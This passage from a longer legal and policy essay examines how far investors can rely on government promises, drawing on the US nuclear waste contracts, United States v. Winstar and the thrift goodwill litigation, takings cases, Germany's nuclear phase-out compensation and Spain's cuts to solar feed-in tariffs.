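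A company that wants to build a reactor has little choice but to accept these terms, because the 1982 act makes a waste contract a condition of the licence. Owners of older reactors keep the original contract, so the government has honoured its debt to existing investors while offering new investors less.

Little evidence suggests that the broken promise has kept investors away. Companies had announced plans for up to 30 new reactors by late 2008, ten years after the department missed its deadline. Most of those plans stalled when natural gas became cheap, and only two of the reactors, both in Georgia, have started up. Of the 13 American reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022, seven could not compete in their electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three closed under agreements with state regulators. Rising demand for electricity, partly from data centres, has since revived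 interest, and the owners of three closed reactors plan to restart them.

The waste contract matters less to these investors because storage is a small part of a reactor's cost and the spent fuel can stay where it is for decades. They have pushed harder for help with construction. The Georgia reactors had $12 billion in federal loan guarantees, and in June 2026 the Department of Energy offered $17.5 billion in loans towards ten large reactors (Walton 2026, *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*). A company receives these loans while it is still building, so it does not have to trust a government 70 years in the future.

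## United States v. Winstar and the law of broken government promises

The owners of spent nuclear fuel could collect damages because they had a contract with the government. It was less clear how much protection such a contract gave when Congress changed the law, until the Supreme Court decided United States v. Winstar, a case about savings banks, in 1996.

### Goodwill in place of cash

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. A federal fund insured the deposits but could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. Closing them all would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion in 1985, when the fund had $4.55 billion, according to Justice David Souter's main opinion in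 the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

The regulators therefore asked healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. The failing thrifts owed more than their assets were worth, and the fund had little cash to make up the difference. Instead, the regulators let the buyer record the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital that every thrift had to hold against losses. Goodwill normally means what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, for example because customers trust its name, but supervisory goodwill was only the failing thrift's shortfall.

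The buyer could also write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years. It carried the old mortgages below face value and booked the discount as income over about seven years. Suppose the goodwill and the discount are both 700, and the write-off takes 35 years. For the first seven years, the thrift reports 100 of income and 20 of expense each year, for a paper profit of 80. Then the income stops, and the thrift reports a loss of 20 a year for the next 28 years.

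In 1981, Glendale Federal, a profitable California thrift with a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, the merger would have immediately left Glendale insolvent by about $460 million. Glendale's accountants estimated that the deal saved the insurance fund about $800 million.

In 1989 Congress passed a law that excluded goodwill from a thrift's core capital, with a partial exception that ran out by 1995. Congress had a good reason, since goodwill cannot be used to repay depositors. But the buyers had already taken on the debts, so this was also the kind of reversal that Kydland and Prescott had described. More than 500 thrifts reported failing at least one of the new capital requirements. Regulators seized Winstar's and Statesman's thrifts, which investors had formed through such takeovers. Glendale survived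 by raising a great deal of private capital, and all three companies sued the government.

### Three defences

The thrifts won seven to two, but the seven justices did not agree on why. Souter wrote for at most four of them, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately for three.

The government argued that one legislature cannot bind the next, a principle that the English jurist William Blackstone stated in 1765. Souter replied that the thrifts were not trying to bind Congress, since they accepted that the new capital rules applied to them and asked only for money. He compared the contracts to Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a person who promises that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can make it rain, so the promise can only mean that the speaker will pay if it doesn't. Likewise, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the law, so Souter read their promise as one to bear the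 cost if it did. Any other reading would have made Glendale's decision "madness", because the capital rules changed often, three times in 1982 alone.

The second defence was that a government gives up a sovereign power only if the contract says so in unmistakable terms. Souter held that this rule applies only when enforcing the contract would block the government from using the power, which paying damages would not do. Scalia thought the rule did apply but that the thrifts had met it. He reasoned that if the government had promised to regulate in a certain way only for as long as it chose to, it had promised nothing.

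Scalia also objected that almost every contract is in effect a promise to perform or pay damages, so calling these contracts "risk-shifting" explained little. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, added that a court cannot tell whether damages amount to an exemption from a law until it has calculated them. Both objections have some force, but they matter less for a new contract, because a clause stating that the government will pay for losses caused by later legislation should satisfy both Souter's test and Scalia's.

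The third defence was that a general law cannot breach a particular contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the army lost money because the government's railway administration stopped carrying silk by freight. The Court refused him damages because the embargo was a "public and general" act. Souter wrote that the 1989 law was different because a substantial part of its effect was to release the government from its own contracts, as members of Congress had pointed out during the debate. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

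His second answer, which four justices supported, was that a change in the law excuses a private company from a contract only if both sides had assumed the law would stay the same. The thrifts had bargained over the accounting treatment because it might change. An AI company or a reactor owner would probably need this second answer, because a broad safety law that incidentally disrupted a few government contracts would look more like the silk embargo than the 1989 act.

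### What the thrifts recovered

The Court left the amount of damages to the lower courts, which had three ways to measure them. A thrift could claim the profits it would have earned, the costs it had incurred by relying on the promise, or the value of what it had given the government.

In April 1999 a trial judge awarded Glendale $908.9 million, much of it for the benefit the government had received. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, threw out the award in 2001 in *Glendale Federal Bank, FSB v. United States*. It found that costs incurred in reliance on the promise were a firmer basis for damages, according to FindLaw's *Glendale Fed. Bank, FSB v. US* (2001). The trial judge then awarded $381 million, which the appeals court upheld in August 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Loses Ruling in Challenge by S&L*. The Justice Department's *United States v. Glendale*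 notes that Glendale was still seeking another $528 million, which the appeals court had refused.

Other thrifts had mixed results. Anchor Savings won $356 million after the loss of its goodwill forced it to sell its East Coast branches and a profitable mortgage business, according to the law firm Jones Day (2009). In *Globe Savings Bank, FSB v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit upheld most of an award for lost profits, so a company can recover lost profits if it can prove them. Proving them would be difficult for a company whose technology has not yet earned any.

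The cases were also slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* counted 120 of them, with claims of $20 billion to $30 billion. By July 2001, five years after the Supreme Court's ruling, the trial court had closed only 15, nine by dismissal and six by settlement. The shareholders of one bank, Meritor, litigated for nearly 19 years, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Slattery, et al v. USA* (2018).

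Accounts from the FDIC, the agency that took over deposit insurance for thrifts, show that the Treasury paid about $625 million for goodwill cases in 2005, $5 million in 2004, and about $21 million in 2002 and 2003. These payments total roughly 2% of the $30 billion that the thrifts had claimed, although many cases were still open. Claims are a poor measure of losses, since plaintiffs have every reason to ask for too much, but a thrift that expected to recover most of its claim would have been badly disappointed.

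When banks failed in large numbers after 2008, the FDIC instead promised many of their buyers that it would pay a fixed share, usually 80% or more, of the losses on specified loans. A later change in the capital rules would not cancel those payments. The FDIC also had the money to make this offer, which the thrift regulators of the 1980s lacked.

### Oil leases off North Carolina

Two oil companies, Mobil and Marathon, won a simpler remedy. In 1981 each paid about $78 million for leases off North Carolina. The leases entitled them only to seek the series of permits they needed to drill, under the laws then in force. In 1990 Congress passed the Outer Banks Protection Act, which temporarily barred the Interior Department from approving any exploration plan there.

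The companies asked for their money back, but the government argued that they had lost nothing, because North Carolina objected to the drilling and they might never have obtained the permits. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one in *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), as the Oil & Gas Journal's *High court upholds damages due oil firms for voided leases* (2000) reported. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion, quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Mobil Oil Exploration and Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States*, held that the government had repudiated the contracts and "must give the companies their money back", whether or not the leases would ever have made a profit.

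Restitution suits an investor in an uncertain technology, who can prove what it paid the government but not what it would have earned. However, restitution covers only money paid to the government, and federal law allows interest on a contract claim against the United States only if the contract or a statute expressly provides for it. On remand, the Federal Circuit upheld judgments of $78.26 million for Mobil and $78.24 million for Marathon, almost exactly what they had paid 20 years earlier, although consumer prices had nearly doubled since then.

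### Claims without a contract

An investor without a contract has to rely on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of just compensation. The easiest case to win is a physical taking, in which the government occupies or acquires the property. During the Second World War, the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike but left their managers in charge. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was still a taking and that the government owed one small company for losses that federal control had caused.

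Regulation is much harder to challenge. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), judges have usually weighed three things: how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. Penn Central wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The company lost, partly because it could keep earning money from the station as it always had. Owners usually lose, but results are hard to predict because judges have never given the three factors fixed weights.

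A government assurance can improve the owner's chances. Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency data on its safety, which can cost millions of dollars to produce. Monsanto sued to stop the agency from publishing its data or using the data to assess rivals' products. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the answer depended on when the company had submitted the data:

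| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use for rivals be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only limited protection, which the law spelled out | No, if the agency kept to those limits |

The explicit guarantee in the middle period gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation, which the Constitution protected even without a contract. But the company could not stop the agency from using the data and could only seek compensation afterwards. Congress could also withdraw the guarantee for later submissions by changing the law. A company that disliked the new terms could withhold its data, but then it could not sell the pesticide in the United States. The Department of Energy later treated reactor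 owners similarly when it left the old waste contracts in place and wrote a weaker one for new reactors.

### Bans on dangerous businesses

Investors have the weakest claims when the government bans something as harmful. Such a ban relies on the police power, the government's authority to protect health, safety and morals, and the government usually doesn't have to compensate anyone for using it.

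In 1867 Mississippi sold a company the right to run lotteries for 25 years, but it soon outlawed lotteries. The company argued that its charter was a contract. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court let the ban stand because "the legislature cannot bargain away the police power of a State". The charter could not keep the lottery open, but the company had not asked for damages. Souter relied on a similar distinction between blocking a law and seeking damages for it in *Winstar*, where the thrifts wanted money and did not try to stop Congress from regulating.

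Peter Mugler, who built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, did not even have a charter. A few years later the state banned the making and sale of alcohol except for purposes such as medicine. The building was worth $10,000 as a brewery but at most $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Court held that a state does not take property when it prevents an owner from using it in a way the legislature considers harmful. Kansas had allowed brewing when Mugler built, but it had never assured him that the law would stay the same.

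In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close because it wanted their equipment and workers for more urgent uses, not because gold mining was harmful. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court denied the owners compensation, largely because the government had never occupied or used the mines. A judge on the U.S. Court of Claims had argued earlier, in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, that nobody could measure and pay for every loss in an all-out war, and that Congress should decide which to cover. Justice John Marshall Harlan II, dissenting in the Supreme Court, thought the order had given the government practically everything that seizing the mines would have.

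Together, *Pewee Coal* and *Central Eureka* give the government an odd incentive. It owes compensation if it takes over a business and keeps it running, but it may owe nothing if it closes the same business down. A government that fears a technology can therefore spend less by banning it than by buying it.

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) limits this power somewhat. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then barred him from building on them. Scalia, writing for the Court, held that a rule that removes all economically valuable use of land is a taking, however good its reason. But he made an exception for uses that the ordinary law of property and nuisance had never allowed, and new knowledge can show that a previously accepted use is a nuisance. In his example, the state could order the owner of a nuclear power station to remove it without compensation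 if it turned out to stand on an earthquake fault, even if nobody had known about the fault when the station was built.

The rule in *Lucas* also gives little help to technology companies whose main assets are designs, software or machines, because it is about land. Scalia wrote that owners of other property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if they use it for sale or manufacture.

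### What a guarantee could secure

A contract can protect a company much better, but the official who signs it must have authority to make the promise. The thrift regulators had that authority because Congress had expressly allowed them to guarantee buyers against loss. Federal officials generally cannot promise money that Congress has not provided, so an open-ended guarantee to a technology company would almost certainly need its own statute.

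The contract should identify the legal changes it covers and state that the government will pay for the losses they cause. In a similar thrift case, *Guaranty Financial Services v. Ryan* (1991), the buyer lost because its contract let the government change the capital rules without owing anything. Glendale's experience suggests that the contract should also set a formula for damages, and the oil companies' experience suggests that it should provide for interest. Without interest, $100 paid after 15 years is worth about $48 at a discount rate of 5%.

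Even a contract like this would not stop Congress from banning the product or taking over the company. It would only require the government to pay, and might not require even that if the banned product were dangerous enough. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Court suggested that the police power might sometimes cancel even the government's debts. Scalia saw no such problem in *Winstar* because the 1989 law dealt with ordinary commercial risks. A ban meant to prevent mass deaths would be a harder case, which *Winstar* did not settle.

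It is also difficult to guarantee against taxes. Souter treated a claim for a tax refund differently from a claim for damages because refunding a tax has the same effect as blocking it, so a promise not to tax must be unmistakable. In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), oil companies had leased tribal land in return for royalties, and the tribe later added a tax on the oil they extracted, much as Venezuela did in 2006. The leases did not mention taxes, and the companies had to pay.

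An express promise has a better chance of being enforced. In his separate opinion in *Winstar*, Breyer pointed out that the Court had enforced several promises by states not to tax a company. But those cases relied on a clause of the Constitution that binds only the states, and Souter conceded that the limits on Congress were "somewhat obscure". Investors have won when Congress took back a particular tax benefit. The homebuilder Centex took over failing thrifts on the understanding that it could deduct certain losses from its taxable income even though the government reimbursed them. Congress cancelled the deduction in 1993, and the Federal Circuit held that this breached the contract's implied duty of good faith. A company could use that ruling against a tax aimed at its own guarantee, but probably not against a higher tax on all corporate profits. Its case against a windfall tax on a whole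 industry would be somewhere in between.

All these contract claims also depend on the government's consent to be sued, which Congress can withdraw. In 1933 Congress cancelled the government's promise to pay its bondholders in gold. The Supreme Court held in *Perry v. United States* (1935) that Congress had no power to do so, but awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown a loss. Six months later, Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits over the gold promises.

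## Germany's closure of its nuclear plants

*Winstar* left open whether a government guarantee would survive a ban on something dangerous. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a closely related question in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The German parliament had extended the operating lives of the country's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years in late 2010, then revoked the extension in 2011 because of the Fukushima accident in Japan, although the German plants had not become any less safe in between.

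### From quotas to closing dates

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power around 2000, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. The coalition negotiated terms with the four big utilities, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, and parliament put them into law in 2002. Each plant had no set closing date but received a quota of electricity and had to close after producing it. Owners could transfer quota from older plants to newer ones. The quotas assumed a working life of 32 years per plant, according to Fehling and Overkamp's law-journal commentary on the judgment. The government meant this to be long enough for the owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit, and it guaranteed that they could run the plants undisturbed in the meantime.

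RWE also received quota for a plant at Mülheim-Kärlich that had already shut down permanently. In return, it dropped its application for a new licence and a legal claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

A coalition of conservatives and liberals took office in 2009 and wanted to keep nuclear power for longer, as a bridge to other sources. On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to add about 1,804 terawatt-hours to the quotas, roughly what one German reactor would produce in 180 years. From January 2011 the plants also had to pay a new tax of €145 per gram of nuclear fuel, according to JURIST's *Germany top court rules nuclear fuel tax illegal* (2017). The companies later argued that they had agreed to the tax only in return for the extra years (Fox Business' *German high court rules tax on nuclear fuel unconstitutional*).

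The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Japanese plant. Five days later the German environment ministry announced a moratorium, and the state governments ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) criticizes officials for doing this without independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety.

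A new law that took effect on 6 August 2011 cancelled the extra quotas, closed eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. Parliament later allowed the final three to run until 15 April 2023, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The three-month shutdown also led to lawsuits. RWE sued within weeks, and in 2013 a court in the state of Hesse held that the order to shut its two Biblis reactors was illegal because officials had not properly consulted the company. E.ON and EnBW later claimed about €380 million and €260 million in damages. Both lost because they had not challenged the order immediately, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*.

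### Why the closure was not an expropriation

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in the Constitutional Court, though not the original decision to phase out nuclear power. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, and German public bodies cannot normally invoke the constitution's guarantee of property. The court made an exception for Vattenfall because a company owned by a foreign state would otherwise have had no protection against German legislation.

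The companies argued that the law expropriated them, which under the German constitution would have required compensation. The judges replied that expropriation means taking property from its owner and acquiring it for the state or someone else. The utilities still owned their reactors, and nobody had acquired the cancelled quotas. Under this definition, a rule that limits what owners may do with their property is not an expropriation, even if it destroys nearly all the property's value. The operating licences did not count as property, since a licence only lifts a ban on a dangerous activity.

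The court had a practical reason for this narrow definition. When a state wants to get rid of property rather than acquire it, the property is usually a problem in itself, such as a dangerous breed of dog or the proceeds of a crime. Having to compensate every owner would make such problems much harder to deal with. American judges reached a similar result in the cases of the Kansas brewery and the wartime gold mines.

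But the German owners still had some protection, because even a law that only limits the use of property has to be proportionate, and sometimes it is proportionate only if the government compensates them. The court therefore weighed each of the owners' losses against the public interest in closing the plants early. It gave parliament broad discretion, because the state had encouraged and subsidised nuclear power from the start, the technology carried extreme risks, and nobody had solved the problem of its waste.

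### A change of mind about the same risk

The companies' best argument was that parliament had contradicted itself. In late 2010 it had accepted the known risk for another 12 years, and a few months later it rejected the same risk without having learned anything new about German reactors. The judges largely accepted these facts. By 2016 hardly anyone thought that Fukushima had revealed a new danger in the German plants, and the sponsors of the 2011 law had spoken only of reassessing the risk.

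The court upheld the early closure anyway. Closing a plant 12 years sooner removes 12 years of risk, even if the yearly risk is small and has been known all along. A reactor accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, so whether to accept the risk is largely a political choice that depends on what the public will tolerate. Parliament could therefore respond to an event that had changed only how people saw the danger.

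The judges set some limits on this. A serious interference with property must serve a weighty public interest, based on dangers that are realistic rather than merely feared. If owners have invested in justified reliance on the law, a wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden reversal.

The judges applied a stricter test to the 2002 quotas, which parliament had granted to soften the phase-out. To end such an arrangement early, a government must expect that keeping it would seriously harm important public interests. A new political view of the risk is not enough on its own.

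### What the government still owed

The court held that the utilities were entitled to no compensation for the 1,804 TWh of extra quota. Parliament had granted it for reasons of energy and climate policy, and the utilities had neither earned it through their own investment nor given up other rights for it. They had also held it too briefly to build their businesses around it.

This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The utilities had accepted the fuel tax and agreed to pay into a development fund, so by their account they had paid for the extra years. The court left the fund payments to the separate contract that governed them. Its reasoning also favours a government that changes its mind quickly. If Germany had reversed the extension in 2020, the owners would have had ten years to adapt to it, and their claim would presumably have been stronger.

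The unused 2002 quotas were different because they compensated the owners for losing the freedom to run, without a time limit, plants they had paid for. Under the new closing dates, Vattenfall would be unable to produce about 46 TWh, or 30% of its original quota, and RWE between 36 and 42 TWh. E.ON and EnBW, by contrast, had spare capacity. Much of Vattenfall's loss came from the Krümmel plant, which had to close after about 27 years. It was the only plant to fall well short of 32 years, and the government had given no safety reason for singling it out.

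Vattenfall and RWE could in theory have sold their leftover quota, but E.ON and EnBW were the only possible buyers and could have set the price. Letting Vattenfall and RWE use the leftover quota themselves would have added only about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with 262 years in the 2002 quotas. Parliament could have avoided the problem without postponing the final closing date by arranging the earlier ones differently.

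The government also had to pay some compensation for investments that the owners had made because of the extension and that became worthless when it was reversed. RWE, for instance, said that without the extension it would have closed Biblis A by mid-2011 and not spent more on refitting it. The court protected only money spent between the Bundestag's vote on 28 October 2010 and the moratorium of 16 March 2011. A company that had invested earlier, relying on the coalition's stated plans, had done so at its own risk.

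The judges gave parliament until June 2018 to fix these defects and let it choose how. It could extend some plants' lives, make the quotas easier to sell on fair terms, or pay compensation, which did not have to match the full value of the lost electricity.

### The 2021 settlement

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it never took effect. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that parliament still had not done what the court had ordered in 2016. The government then reached a deal with the utilities in March 2021. The exact sums are in the contract, Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021).

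DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* puts the claimed losses at about €19 billion, and the anti-nuclear group WISE International breaks the total down by company. The RWE figure is an analysts' estimate.

| Company | For unused 2002 quotas (€ million) | For wasted investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) | Claimed loss (€ million) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 | 4,700 | 30% |
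| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 | about 6,000 | 15% |
| EnBW | – | 80.0 | 80.0 | – | – |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 | 8,000 | 0.5% |
| All | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 | about 19,000 | 13% |

Some of the gap may reflect inflated claims, as with the American thrifts, but most of it comes from the court's refusal to require payment for the extension. The 2011 law stopped the utilities from producing nearly 1,880 TWh that they would otherwise have been allowed to produce, and the government paid for about 74 TWh of that, or about 4%.

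The government paid a reasonably generous €33.22 per megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours) for that 4%. E.ON, which could still use some of Vattenfall's quota, refused to pay more than €13.92. The two companies agreed on a sale of 13 TWh at E.ON's price, and the government made up the difference. Vattenfall received another €181 million from E.ON, according to the environment ministry's summary of the deal, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

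The payments also had to cover any interest since August 2011. In return, the utilities dropped all their lawsuits over the 2011 law and promised not to bring new ones. A company that broke this promise by going back to investment arbitration would have to repay everything.

### Vattenfall's arbitration

Unlike the German companies, Vattenfall, a Swedish investor, could sue Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment agreement that also matters in the Spanish solar cases. It sued in May 2012, arguing that Germany had unlawfully expropriated its investments and treated it unfairly. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, an entry in the UN trade body's database of such cases, records a claim of €4.7 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government’s nuclear phase-out* instead describes a €6 billion lawsuit, on which the German government had by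 then spent about €21.7 million.

The case lasted nine years. Germany tried and failed to have it dismissed, arguing that European Union law ruled out such a claim, and twice tried to disqualify arbitrators. Under the settlement, Vattenfall withdrew the case before the tribunal had decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. The dispute was about whether the owners should receive compensation once a democracy had decided to close their nuclear plants early. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), the arbitrators' closing order, remarks that it was never about whether Germany should have nuclear plants.

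It is hard to tell how much the treaty helped Vattenfall. The company recovered a larger share of its claim than RWE or E.ON, but it had also lost a larger share of its 2002 quota, and the government paid it the same price per megawatt-hour as RWE. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that the settlement was far too generous, because investors usually inflate their claims and Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. The threat of arbitration may have raised the price for all the companies, but the settlement terms don't show that it did.

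### The fuel tax

The utilities got much more money back from the nuclear fuel tax, which raised €6.285 billion in total. The tax stayed in force until the end of 2016, although Germany had cancelled the plants' extra operating years in 2011.

The court struck down the fuel tax in April 2017 for a reason unrelated to the broken promise. The German constitution lists the kinds of tax that the federal and state governments may collect, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) held that parliament cannot invent others. Parliament had classed the fuel tax as a consumption tax, but the judges held that such taxes are meant to fall on private spending, whereas reactor fuel is something a company uses to make its product. Two judges disagreed with this reasoning but would have struck the tax down anyway because the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had not consented to it.

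The ruling made the tax void from the beginning, so the government had to repay about €6.3 billion. E.ON had paid about €2.8 billion of it, RWE €1.7 billion and EnBW €1.44 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *German high court rules nuclear fuel tax illegal*.

The refund was more than two and a half times the compensation for the closures. It returned part of what the utilities believed they had paid for the extension, but since this was their own money, it did not make up for lost production. They received it because of a rule about the division of tax powers. If parliament had chosen a permitted type of tax, the utilities might have lost the extra years and still had to pay.

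### Two readings of the outcome

One can see the result as a fair division of a changed risk. The owners of a heavily subsidised and dangerous technology had to expect that the public might stop tolerating it. When that happened, the government compensated them for rights they had received in exchange for something else and for money they had spent in good faith, but not for additional rights they had been given a few months earlier.

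An investor could just as easily conclude that long-term assurances are worth little. Parliament extended the plants' operating lives by an average of 12 years, then withdrew the extension within a year without paying for it. The owners waited ten years for the compensation they did receive, and the court had to tell parliament twice to provide it.

The second reading fits the 2010 extension well, but the 2002 promise held up much better. The utilities could use nearly all of the quotas they were promised in 2002, and the government paid for most of the rest. The clearest example is the quota for Mülheim-Kärlich, which RWE received in exchange for giving up a legal claim. The court thought this quota deserved at least as much protection as any other. An investor who wants a lasting promise from a government like Germany's should therefore give up something definite in return and have the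 exchange written down.

The 2002 law had already banned new nuclear plants, so investors could not punish Germany for its reversal by refusing to fund them. The government therefore did not face the threat that restrains governments in Thomas and Worrall's model. Germany still wanted private money for wind and solar power, and attracted it by guaranteeing a price for each kilowatt-hour.

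## Spain's cuts to guaranteed solar payments

Spain also attracted private money to solar power by guaranteeing a price, then cut the payments between 2010 and 2014. A solar plant costs very little to run once the panels are up, so nearly all of its income is left over after running costs. The government could therefore remove much of the profit by lowering the payments, while the owners kept their plants.

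### The 2007 offer

Spain's Royal Decree 661/2007 allowed solar plants to sell all their electricity at a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff (BOE 2007). Wholesale electricity cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour that year.

| Type of plant | Tariff for the first 25 years (cents per kWh) | Tariff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic, up to 100 kW | 44.04 | 35.23 |
| Photovoltaic, 100 kW to 10 MW | 41.75 | 33.40 |
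| Photovoltaic, 10 to 50 MW | 22.98 | 18.38 |
| Solar thermal (mirrors heat a fluid that drives a turbine) | 26.94 | 21.55 |

The tariffs would rise each year by the rate of consumer price inflation, minus 0.25 percentage points until the end of 2012 and 0.5 points after that.

The government would review the tariffs in 2010 and then every four years. A new tariff would not apply to any plant that had started up before 1 January of the second year after the review, so a plant that opened in 2008 was exempt from the 2010 review and all later ones. The exemption resembled a stabilisation clause, but it was in a decree that the government could repeal, and no investor had a signed contract. The same article required the reviews to guarantee reasonable returns, judged against the cost of money in the capital markets. Investors later relied on the exemption, while Spain maintained that it had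 only ever guaranteed a reasonable return.

### Nine times the target

The government wanted 371 MW of photovoltaic plants by 2010. The industry passed 85% of that target in August 2007, three months after the decree appeared. In late September the government gave a year's notice that it would close the tariff to new plants, and developers hurried to finish in time. Spain had 1,000 MW by May 2008 and about 3,400 MW by the end of the year. A new decree (BOE, 2008) set up a separate, less generous scheme for later plants.

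The tariff fell by almost half for plants above 10 MW, which gave developers a strong reason to register one large solar farm as a group of small ones. In 2010 the government observed that many photovoltaic plants belonged to such groups (BOE, 2010).

Payments for 371 MW of solar panels would total about €250 million a year if the panels ran for the equivalent of 1,600 hours a year at full power and earned 41.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the same assumptions, payments for 3,400 MW would total about €2.3 billion a year, and the government had offered to pay for 25 years.

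Consumers were supposed to cover this through charges on their electricity bills, but the government set those charges too low. According to the preamble of Spain's 2013 electricity law, income from the charges rose by 122% between 2004 and 2012, while the costs they were meant to cover rose by 197%. The accumulated debt, known as the tariff deficit, had passed €26 billion by 2013. Solar power was only one cause of the deficit, which began years before the solar boom because successive governments did not want to raise household bills.

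### The cuts of 2010 to 2014

| Measure | Effect on solar plants |
|---|---|
| Royal Decree 1565/2010 and later amendments | The photovoltaic tariff would stop, at first after 25 years and in the final version after 30 |
| Royal Decree-Law 14/2010 | Photovoltaic plants could get the tariff for only a limited number of hours a year |
| Law 15/2012 | A 7% levy on all producers' electricity revenue from 2013 |
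| Royal Decree-Law 2/2013 | Yearly increases followed a measure of inflation that usually ran lower |
| Royal Decree-Law 9/2013, with details in June 2014 | A "reasonable return" replaced the tariff, for existing plants too |

A 100 kW plant with fixed panels that produced 150,000 kWh a year, the equivalent of 1,500 hours at full power, earned about €66,000 a year at the 2007 tariff. From 2011 to 2013 the cap for such a plant was 1,250 hours, so it had to sell the last 25,000 kWh at the market price. If that price was 5 cents per kWh, its income fell to about €56,300. The levy then took another €3,900, which left the owner with 21% less than under the original offer.

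The 2013 reform went much further. The government set the reasonable return at the average yield on ten-year Spanish government bonds plus three percentage points, which came to 7.398% before tax for existing plants. It applied this rate to the standard cost of an efficient plant of the same type, regardless of what the owner had spent. It also calculated the return over the plant's whole life, so high past earnings reduced future payments.

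Suppose a plant cost 100, earned 12 a year after running costs in its first five years, and had 25 years left. It would have needed to earn about 8.4 a year over all 30 years to return 7.398%. Because it had earned more than that in the first five years, it could now earn only about 6.5 a year, 46% less than before. If loan repayments were 8 a year, the owners had been keeping 4 a year and now fell 1.5 short.

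Eiser, a British fund, and its Luxembourg affiliate had invested about €126 million in three solar thermal plants that had borrowed heavily. The arbitrators in their case accepted that the investment was worth about €4 million after Spain's reform.

### Suing under the Energy Charter Treaty

Investors who challenged the reforms in Spanish courts lost completely in almost all cases, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Foreign investors could instead use arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which has been in force since 1998 and lets an investor from one member country sue another member. Three arbitrators usually hear the case. Each side normally chooses one, and the third presides.

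Many of these cases run under a 1965 convention administered by the World Bank's arbitration centre. More than 150 countries have ratified it, and their courts must recognise the centre's awards as binding, as Blasket Renewable Investments' *Brief in Opposition* (2025) explains. Blasket holds several awards against Spain.

The treaty forbids expropriation without compensation. It also requires "fair and equitable treatment" as part of a duty to create stable conditions for investors. The second protection proved far more useful to the solar investors, because they still owned working plants.

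### Why Charanne lost

Charanne, a Dutch company, and Construction Investments, a Luxembourg company, together owned about 21.5% of T-Solar, a Spanish photovoltaic company. They challenged only the 2010 measures and left the 2013 reform to a separate case. Spain objected that two Spaniards controlled both companies. The arbitrators replied that only the place of incorporation matters under the treaty, so Spaniards who invested through a foreign holding company could get protection that those who invested directly could not.

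In January 2016 the tribunal rejected the claim by two votes to one. It found no expropriation, because the companies still had their shares and T-Solar was still making a profit. A fall in value counts as expropriation only if it is large enough to amount to losing the property.

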